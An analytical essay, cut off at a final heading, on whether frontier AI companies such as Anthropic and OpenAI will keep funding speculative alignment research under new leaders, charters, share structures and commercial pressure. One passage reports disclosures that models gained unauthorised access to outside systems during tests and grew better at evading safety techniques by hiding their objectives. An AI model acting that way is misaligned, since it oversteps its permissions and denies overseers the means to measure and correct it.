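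Frontier AI companies recruit from a small, closely connected group of people. Their funding for speculative alignment research could survive many changes of leader and then fall at all of them within a few years if opinion in that group changed or the research stopped being worth doing in-house.

### Founders

Founders usually have more power than hired chief executives and a longer attachment to the company, so they are the leaders most likely to pay for something that others would not. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) compared 2,327 large listed US firms between 1992 and 2002. Founders ran 361 of them for at least part of that time, and the founder-led firms spent up to 22% more on R&D than the others.

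Founders may stay because a company has good prospects, and good prospects are also a reason to spend on research. Fahlenbrach therefore tried to isolate the founder's influence using two facts about a company's past: whether it bore a founder's name when it first sold shares to the public, and whether it had incorporated before 1940. Each helps to predict whether a founder is still in charge. But the method works only if neither fact is connected with R&D in any other way, and that is doubtful for a company's age.

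The results on budgets are different in studies of founders who died or fell ill. *‘Til death do us part* (Fitzgerald, 2022) examines 212 founders whom death or illness forced out as chief executive of a listed US company. It matches each firm with one of similar size in the same industry whose founder stayed, and compares how the two changed, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between them. R&D spending remained at a similar level in both groups, but the firms that lost their founders produced about 10% fewer patents of their own.

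The successors were also 50% more likely to buy other companies, often for their technology. Their firms ended up worth about as much as firms that had kept their founders. So a hired chief executive might keep paying for research and also get more of it by buying other companies.

Lee, Kim and Bae (2020), in *Founder CEOs and innovation*, found a bigger drop in research output after chief executives died suddenly between 1979 and 2002. When a hired chief executive replaced a founder, the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by 43.8%, even after allowing for R&D spending. The larger figure partly reflects the different measure, since a company can lose its few most influential inventions with little change in its total number of patents. Founder-led firms also produced more exploratory patents and more of the very best and very worst patents.

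Lee and colleagues, like Fitzgerald, found no evidence that founders put more money into R&D, but they did find that inventors left after the founder did. This suggests that a research programme could decline even if nobody cuts its budget, because the people who knew how to use the money leave and their replacements choose safer projects.

Fahlenbrach's result is compatible with the others. Research-heavy industries may have more founders in charge, or founders may set a high budget that becomes normal and stays in place after they leave. In the second case, the founder caused the spending even though it continues without them.

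### Applying this to AI companies

These studies suggest that a new chief executive would leave a frontier company's total research budget roughly unchanged. That is only mildly reassuring about alignment. If a company spent $10 billion a year on research, including $200 million on speculative alignment work, closing the whole alignment programme would reduce the total by 2%, which is too small a change for any of the R&D studies to detect reliably. If the company moved the money to another research team, the total would not change at all.

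The forecast is also an average over hundreds of companies, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A single new leader's decision therefore matters much more here than it does for R&D at small manufacturers. Even if most new leaders would leave alignment research alone, one who cut it could end a large part of the world's work on some problems.

Several of these companies, including Anthropic and Meta, still have founders in charge, so they have never had the change of chief executive that would separate the founder's influence from the company's. The nearest comparison is the deaths studied by Fitzgerald and by Lee and colleagues, and both studies suggest tracking research output and staff. But successors at the firms in those studies could judge research by its patents and products. Much speculative alignment research produces neither, so a sceptical successor would have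 less reason to keep it.

Good works are also an imperfect comparison for alignment research, because some AI leaders think their own future products will need it. In that respect it is more like a drug company's early work on a disease that may become common. A successor may disagree, since forecasts about AI differ far more than most managers' forecasts of demand for an established product. A change of leader therefore probably affects alignment research more than it affects ordinary R&D, even if every leader wants only profit.

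When an AI company's leader leaves during a dispute about its direction, a later fall in alignment funding may reflect what the board or the remaining executives already wanted. OpenAI's leadership changes were not caused by illness or death, so they cannot by themselves show how much the departing leaders' convictions had affected alignment funding.

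## What company charters and ownership rules require

If a company's legal documents required it to spend a set budget or share of its computing power on alignment research, that funding would depend less on later leaders' opinions. No such requirement appears in OpenAI's Charter, in the conditions attached to its 2025 restructuring, or in the published accounts of Anthropic's rules. These documents mostly set out who chooses the directors, and the directors and managers decide what to spend.

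### What a public benefit corporation must do

A public benefit corporation in Delaware names a public purpose in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company and sets its basic rules. Its directors must balance that purpose, shareholders' returns, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law sets no weights for the three interests, so a board can claim to have balanced them whether it spends a tenth or a thousandth of its research money on alignment.

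Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so a wealthy employee or a small fund could bring a case.

A lawsuit over a cut to alignment work would be difficult to win. Delaware law protects a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless nobody of sound judgment would have approved it. A board that heard from its researchers, discussed the cut and recorded its reasons would probably be safe. The company must also report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the board chooses the standards. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. Kreps added that people inside the Silicon Valley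 bubble might not ask the right questions about this.

Public benefit corporation status matters more when someone wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter. Elon Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

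Weiss (2026) points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that directors of ordinary Delaware corporations can spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will increase the company's long-run value, and that courts seldom second-guess them. Google and Meta, which are not public benefit corporations, can therefore fund speculative alignment research too. Public benefit status gives directors slightly more freedom to fund this research but almost no obligation to do so.

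Owners can also give up benefit corporation status. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only a board resolution and a simple majority of shareholder votes to do so, unless its charter requires more. Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has a similar law. CNBC revealed in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. During this period, Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. The change does not show that xAI cut any research, but a company's legal purpose does little to constrain an owner who wants to drop it.

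### OpenAI's Charter and its mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 Charter, it said it was "committed to doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to encouraging other developers to adopt that research. The Charter defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It expected to publish less research over time for safety and security reasons, but it also expected sharing safety research to become more important.

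The Charter's commitment to do the "required" research comes close to a duty to fund speculative alignment work, but OpenAI's leaders decide how much is required. A leader who thinks ordinary product testing will be enough could keep the promise with a very small programme. OpenAI once promised a specific amount, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but in an announcement rather than in the Charter.

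The structure OpenAI adopted in 2019 gave the Charter some legal force. The nonprofit controlled a company that could take outside investment, and OpenAI warned investors that the mission and the Charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

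Weiss doubts that capping investors' returns makes them more careful. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to new technology or to sell computing power, and a cap on the returns from their shares does not limit those gains. A cap also makes risky long-term projects less attractive, because investors bear the losses but do not receive the largest gains.

In the worked example of a $200 million research programme, the selfish leader who expected to need the research soon valued success at $5 billion, expected a total payoff of $285 million, and approved the programme. If a cap let the owners keep only the first $2 billion of that success, their expected payoff would fall to $150 million, less than the programme's cost, and a leader acting for them would refuse. The nonprofit would receive the other $3 billion, so a board that really acted for the nonprofit should still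 approve. The effect of a cap on research therefore depends on who controls the board.

OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its US tax filings. In its filing for 2023, it said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, the mission was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Critics noticed that the new version omitted "safely", but it also omitted the promise to operate without financial pressure.

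The new wording in OpenAI's tax filing closely follows the mission sentence in its 2018 Charter, and OpenAI may simply have changed the filing to match. That sentence never contained the word "safely", and the Charter dealt with safety in a separate passage. The edit is slight evidence about what OpenAI's leaders wanted to emphasise. It is no evidence that they had escaped a duty to fund research, since the older wording did not oblige OpenAI to pay for any.

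### The 2025 restructuring

In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to replace this structure. Weiss describes an April 2025 letter in which critics, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the nonprofit from losing control. The two officials had a say because they oversee charities, and OpenAI was a Delaware charity based in California. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit's control, and in October it completed a different restructuring.

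OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, and Microsoft held about 27%. OpenAI argued that this stake would give the Foundation far more money for its mission as the company grew.

Both attorneys general let the plan proceed on conditions. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the company had to adopt the same mission as the Foundation. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can order precautions or stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a board member.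 OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

This rule is stricter than the usual balancing duty, and public officials can enforce it, but it does not set the size of a research budget. It would apply only if the directors treated the budget as a safety question, and even then they might sincerely conclude that spending the money elsewhere would serve the mission better.

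The committee's power to stop a release could indirectly support research. If it blocked a model because nobody could supervise it properly, OpenAI would have a strong commercial reason to pay for research on supervision. An executive who foresaw this would expect a larger payoff from starting the research early. But a committee that approved every model would not create this incentive, and at the time of the restructuring, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

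The Foundation's one large spending promise was $25 billion for health research and what it called AI resilience, with no deadline. Some of the money could pay for alignment research outside OpenAI, but the Foundation's grants are separate from the salaries and chips the company gives its own researchers.

### Anthropic's shares, class by class

Anthropic's founders kept more control for themselves and gave the rest to an outside trust. The company filed for its share offering in October 2026 with five classes of stock, two of which consist of a single share each.

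| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
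| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class A is the stock that the public can buy. The founders also hold about 240 million Class A shares each, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Class N gives business partners the same financial rights without the vote, and generally turns into Class A when they sell to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic has set aside 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its stock, in a fund for public benefit. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund is the closest thing to a fixed commitment in the ownership rules, but it commits Anthropic to giving away stock rather than maintaining a research programme.

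The Class F share's votes decide most questions that go to shareholders. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it, and founders can sell or give away nearly all their other shares without losing their say in how its votes are cast. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as those of Class A. For example, if the founders deadlocked over a proposal and Class A holders voted 60% in favour, 60% of the Class F votes would also be cast in favour. A serious disagreement among the founders about safety could therefore leave the decision to public investors.

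Class T belongs to the trust, which currently has four trustees and one vacant seat. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

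Class E gives employees a vote on "specified protections" (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can vote on some rule changes, but not in the ordinary election of directors.

Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed on these terms on 20 November, with the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. The sale raised about $93.5 billion, up from the $81.3 billion first reported, because the underwriting banks used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that and existing shareholders got the rest. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of Class N shares privately. Investors paid almost $120 billion in total without gaining control of the company.

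### Who could cut the research, and who could stop them

Anthropic's managers set its research budget, and a seven-member board supervises them. The trust alone elects three directors, and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose nominees, but it exempts companies, including Anthropic, in which one shareholder or group has most of the votes.

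Zinner counts the seventh seat as the trust's, which gives it four directors to the founders' three. The trust does elect all four, but in a dispute the founders could block a nominee they expected to side against them.

If Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a founder, decided to halve the alignment programme, the trustees could object, but according to Popular AI, the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They could replace their three directors with people who would defend the research, but those three could overrule Amodei only with the vote of the seventh director, whom the trust cannot remove without the committee's consent. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the directors might not be able to remove a majority.

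A vacancy would weaken the trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the offering, the trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and that the chief executive could break a tie. If the new charter kept that rule, Amodei would make the decision when the board split three to three.

Suppose the founders wanted to keep the programme and the trust's directors wanted to cut it. Four directors could outvote the founders and replace Amodei. The founders' 50.1% of general votes would not let them remove the trust's directors. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, staff who believed in the research could help the founders defend it. Staff could also help the founders override trustees who wanted more of it.

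People already disagreed before the offering about how anyone could overrule the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published enough detail to show otherwise. In the certificate in force in October 2026, loops found no way to do this without the trust's consent, and presumed that the mechanism was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz's reading suggests that the offering has at least clarified who would have to agree.

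For now, the founders set research spending because they manage the company and control three or four board seats. The trust constrains a sustained change of direction more than it constrains any one budget.

Anthropic's founders can keep their voting power for a long time. The Class F share lapses only after the number of founders in the company that holds it has stayed below three for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. When three are left, any two form a majority and can direct 50.1% of the general votes. Those two could decide whether the founders' votes still supported alignment research, even if the four who left had cared about it more.

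After the share lapses, Class A holders, who might include pension funds and other investors with no particular view on AI safety, would elect three directors by ordinary vote. The trust, whose Class T share has no expiry date, would still elect its three directors and nominate the seventh. A founders' majority would no longer back the committee that approves the seventh director. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run the company at that point.

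The trustees would have no money at stake in a decision to cut research, which removes one reason for cutting it, but they would have no obligation to continue it. Judging by their careers, the current trustees know a great deal about public institutions and national security, but none of them is an alignment researcher. They might protect the programme because they trust the experts who ask for it, or close it because they find the work too remote. Since trustees appoint their own successors, their attitude to alignment could gradually change, and no shareholder could correct it.

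### The case for outside control, and the doubts

Anthropic's case for the trust starts from the ordinary rule that corporate directors answer to people with a financial interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to bring the company's governance into line with its mission. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the outside lawyers who designed the trust, traces it to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. The lawyers were defending their own work, but it is reasonable to argue that someone who gains nothing from the profit should have a vote if profit and safety conflict.

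Weiss gives two reasons why that vote may matter less than it seems to. People without a formal vote can still control something the company needs, such as its money, chips or staff, and outside directors may give in to them rather than let the company fail. Well-meaning outsiders may also know too little about the technology to recognise a danger.

The formal power of OpenAI's nonprofit board proved limited in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board then reversed its decision. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, mostly for computing power and infrastructure, fall due in the year from 30 September 2026. Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders and lenders, with contractual rights if it does not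 pay its rent, though Zinner stresses that this does not show that a supplier has used those rights to put pressure on the company. But a trustee who wanted chips moved from products to alignment research would have to consider how Anthropic would pay its bills.

Outside boards do sometimes have power, though. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept control of the brand's social mission after the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements, and several US states sold pension fund investments in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. Fried told Fortune that the board's members could do what they liked, whatever the damage to Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. But the policy did not last, because Unilever later sold the Israeli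 business to a local owner over the board's objections.

Weiss also worries that unusual structures will put off investors and skilled staff. Anthropic's offering is strong evidence that this has not happened to the most successful companies. Investors have also become used to shares that give them little power. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Investors might still refuse such terms from a less successful company. That possibility matters to Weiss's question, which is whether governments should encourage these structures across the industry.

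Anthropic's rules are some evidence of its founders' motives. The founders set up a trust that can elect directors they would not have chosen, which managers interested only in profit would have had little reason to do. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. On those figures, and ignoring tax, $1 million of unprofitable research costs Amodei about $20,000 in share value, of which he would have kept only $4,000. Founders in this position can afford to spend the company's money on their convictions, as insider philanthropists do, but because they personally lose so little, their willingness to do so is weaker evidence of sacrifice.

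A charter could require the company to spend at least 5% of its computing power on alignment each year, with an outside auditor to check the figure and trustees who could sue over a shortfall. Deciding what counted as alignment work would be the hard part. Training on human feedback and automatic code review both grew out of alignment research, so a reluctant management could meet the target by relabelling product work. Someone would still have to judge whether the research was aimed at future dangers, and the choice of that person would matter about as much as the choice of trustees does now.

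Anthropic's structure can preserve its founders' discretion for decades, then pass much of it to trustees who may share their concerns. OpenAI's conditions add a duty that successors will inherit, to put the mission first on safety questions. At both companies, future leaders who sincerely thought speculative alignment research was a waste of money could stop funding it without breaking any rule about how much to spend.

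## What leaders say to the public, to investors and under oath

Company charters leave research budgets to managers, so the managers' reasons for wanting the research matter. They have often explained those reasons, but each audience gives them a motive to shade the truth. A chief executive writing for the public wants to look responsible. A company selling shares wants to attract buyers without giving them grounds to sue later, and a witness in court usually wants to help one side. A statement is better evidence if its audience would rather not hear it, and better still if the speaker later gives something up because of it.

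### Reasons given to the public

The most detailed public explanation is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company's founders thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps beginning within a decade. Nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. The founders compared the problem to chess, where a novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. They did not consider the systems of 2023 an imminent concern. They also accepted that their whole view might be wrong, and that working in AI might have biased them.

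Besides this conviction, the essay gives a commercial reason for part of the research. Anthropic separated "alignment capabilities", which are new methods of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, from "alignment science", which tests whether such methods work. It described the training methods as often economically valuable but made no similar claim about the tests.

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that in the worst case, if controlling very capable AI turned out to be impossible, its role would be to provide the evidence and help persuade the world to stop building such systems. Research that succeeded in this way could end the business that paid for it. A manager interested only in profit would have little reason to fund it, but Anthropic gave up nothing by making the promise at that time.

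OpenAI gave similar reasons in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team and pledged a fifth of its computing power to the work. It wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction, and that nobody had a way to control it. It also planned to share its results and help make other companies' models safe. At Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues argued that work on protections had to begin before dangerous capabilities appeared.

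| Company | Reason given for studying future systems | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very capable AI may arrive soon, and nobody knows how to make it safe | Belief |
| Anthropic | Some alignment methods also make models more useful | Payoff |
| Anthropic | If safety proves impossible, someone must show it and raise the alarm | Value |
| OpenAI | Superintelligence could come within the decade, with no known means of control | Belief |
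| OpenAI | Other companies' models need to be safe too | Value, or fear of a rival's accident |
| Google DeepMind | Protections take time, so work must start before the evidence is clear | Belief |

Half of these reasons are beliefs about the future, and a selfish leader who held those beliefs might pay for the research too. Easier hiring and smoother dealings with regulators are hardly mentioned, but a company would be unlikely to tell the public that those were its reasons for preventing a disaster. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that it never discusses incentives. The founders, funders and employees all stood to gain enormously from moving faster, and Matuschak wanted a proper explanation of why they would hold back.

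Dario Amodei has since been more open about incentives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described how Anthropic uses recruitment to influence its rivals. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, a company whose leaders have no convictions about AI may still fund some alignment research, because it would otherwise lose staff.

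*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) questions how far to trust job candidates' praise for Anthropic's practices. Candidates who want to fit in may praise the practices whether or not they care about them, and rivals would then overestimate how much safety matters to recruits. Rivals that funded alignment research on that basis could cut the funding once they found out.

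### What Anthropic tells investors

US law requires a company's prospectus to describe the main factors that make its shares risky. Buyers who lose money can sue if the prospectus contained a false statement or left out an important fact, and the company can be liable even for an innocent mistake. Adding a warning takes little effort and helps protect the company, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. The regulator does not vouch for the prospectus, as Anthropic had to state on the cover of its own filing.

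*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compared the length of the risk sections in several technology companies' filings and found that Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and reports its acknowledgment that people inside Anthropic shared this concern. The company also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

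Such a warning is weak evidence of conviction, because managers who privately thought the danger absurd would still have had good legal reasons to include it, particularly after years of company statements about the risk. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI, an industry website, pointed out that playing down the danger would contradict public statements by Anthropic's own alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger. The site also noted that securities law assumes the worst outcome for an investor is financial, and there is no settled way to disclose that a product might kill investors.

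Specific admissions are more informative. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened, so a company has to be careful how it describes such incidents. Anthropic also told investors that its models' abilities might improve faster than it could develop and test the corresponding safety measures.

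Another admission comes close to a business case for alignment research. Nolan quotes the filing as stating that Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model could therefore damage the company's own work before it harmed anyone else. Anthropic also reported that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this might make their alignment harder to measure. Any manager who relied on such models would have a commercial reason to fund research into whether they could be trusted, even without any concern for humanity. For this reason, some of the research that Anthropic called for in 2023 is becoming less speculative.

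Anthropic also tells investors that safety attracts business customers. Enterprise contracts bring in about 80% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts will want to know that the agent stays within its instructions. That demand is a good reason to make today's models reliable, but a weaker reason to study models that nobody can buy yet.

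Safety can also put customers off. Amodei has admitted that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point for their own products. In the prospectus, Anthropic listed its political disputes as a risk to sales and warned that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation".

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing presents every harm as a possible cost to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once, for instance, and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti, a business dean who keeps a register of harms from AI, wants the company to publish a second statement about the risks to everyone else. The criticism is fair, but a prospectus is meant to cover costs to investors, so the omissions are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders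 care about.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit" and that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI, must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". But as Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus from the following month, the company made recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and said it would lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

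The two accounts do not quite contradict each other, because a company can pursue something carefully and still depend on it. But their emphasis differs as one would expect given their audiences. Readers would probably overestimate how much profit Anthropic will give up if they read only the essays, and might underestimate it if they read only the prospectus.

### Private remarks, old emails and sworn testimony

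People may speak more freely in private. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, describes a closed meeting that Anthropic held with investors and advisers earlier that year. One director suggested an advertising campaign about the good AI could do, such as discovering drugs. Amodei refused on the spot, saying that AI raised more existential questions than earlier technologies had. One investor described him as more of a religious leader than a chief executive.

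According to the same report, Amodei's safety team at OpenAI feared, before GPT-3's training had begun, that the model might be AGI. Their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by some months. If the story is accurate, Amodei believed dangerous AI was near long before Anthropic needed to sell itself as the careful company. His belief was also badly wrong about GPT-3, as one would expect of a sincere belief held early. We can't infer from this how much profit he would give up for other people's sake.

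The fullest record of what any frontier company's founders said in private comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which made early emails public and put several founders under oath. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused Sam Altman and the company of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. By the time the case came to trial in 2026, Musk was also running a competitor.

In a 2016 email, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told his fellow founders that the company should become less open as it came closer to building powerful AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Elon Musk agreed. In public, OpenAI had mostly described openness as a benefit to humanity. The founders may have believed that too, but the email shows they also knew that publishing helped them hire. OpenAI released the exchange in its own defence, so it is not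 a random sample of what the founders wrote to one another.

Sutskever testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. He also testified that he held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion. His choice still looks like a real sacrifice judged by what he could have expected in 2015, because OpenAI began as a charity with no shares to give him and did not create its profit-making arm until 2019. By 2023, when he helped to lead the Superalignment team, his convictions and his financial interests were no longer so clearly in conflict.

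Other testimony concerned why OpenAI had needed to make a profit. Its side argued that a charity could not raise enough money for the computing power that the mission required. Musk himself had written in 2018 that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year. The need was real, but it is not evidence of the founders' motive, because they would have set up much the same company whether they wanted the money for the mission or for themselves.

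An oath does much less to keep people honest about their motives ten years earlier than about a salary or a date, because nobody can check those motives and people may no longer remember them accurately. The court decided the case on the time limit for suing, so it never ruled on the founders' motives.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test because the company lost business over it. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to 虎嗅网, the company asked for a written promise that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to list Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic gave up the contract rather than drop its conditions.

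In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department carried out its threat. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals court panel upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The prospectus warns that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, and that the company's reputation may suffer however the case ends.

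Losing the contract was a small part of the cost of refusing. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, so $200 million was roughly 2% of a year's sales, even if the Pentagon had paid it all at once. By September 2026 revenue was running at more than $60 billion a year, and the contract was equal to about a third of 1% of that. Being shut out of the federal government and labelled a security risk could cost Anthropic far more, and it had been warned about the label before it refused. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com), some of Anthropic's investors saw the conflict as a major threat and complained that Amodei would not listen to experienced people in the industry.

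Anthropic's leaders were therefore ready to lose money over a principle. Their sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks, since the refusal probably pleased many of the researchers they wanted to hire, and giving in could have angered their existing staff. Revenue also kept growing quickly. But few managers would be confident enough to choose a fight with the US government to help recruitment.

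The dispute's implications for alignment research are less clear. Anthropic refused certain uses of a product it already sold, and someone can feel strongly about surveillance without caring whether a model built in 2030 will deceive its supervisors. The whole industry also followed the Pentagon dispute and would have known within hours if Anthropic had backed down. A company that moved a fifth of its alignment researchers' chips to a product team would probably avoid such scrutiny, because few outsiders would find out. Leaders may therefore be less strict about their principles when they set budgets than when they act in public.

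### Calls to slow down

In his essays, Amodei asks for something that looks more expensive. In September he proposed a three-step plan for pacing AI development. In the first step, the only one Anthropic committed to alone, the company would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

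After employees of several AI companies signed a petition for pacing, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem with slowing down alone. Suppose two companies would each earn $10 billion if both raced and $12 billion if both slowed down, because a disaster would be less likely. If only one slowed down, it would earn $4 billion and its rival $15 billion. Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be richer if they could bind themselves to slow down.

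Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for alignment work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leader who cared only about profit would therefore call for an agreement and refuse to go first. A leader who cared mainly about safety might do the same, thinking that slowing down alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. So a call for coordination is not evidence for either motive over the other.

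The company in front has a further reason to want a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made his proposal, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of an enormous market. Karpf's argument is about whether the industry should police itself, so it does not depend on Amodei being insincere. That same month, according to 虎嗅网, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because its work on safety and alignment was unfinished. This may have been a sacrifice, or it may have been a respectable reason for a delay that OpenAI wanted anyway.

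Past decisions are better evidence than proposals. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, criticised Anthropic's response to a backlash over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Amodei replied by listing nine choices that he said had hurt the company commercially. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners who worked on defending against such attacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

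Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November and made OpenAI famous. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, Amodei said that the company had not wanted to start a race, and that waiting had "real commercial consequences". The early date is some evidence of conviction, because in 2022 Anthropic was small and had no lead to protect. But nobody then knew how popular a chatbot would be, so the expected loss from waiting was smaller than the actual loss.

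The list also comes from the person whose motives are in question, and he had no reason to include decisions that went the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a more mixed record, in which the company sometimes takes bold stands at substantial cost and sometimes does things he finds deeply disappointing. People who cared about both safety and winning would probably behave roughly this way.

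### Whether revenue is only a means

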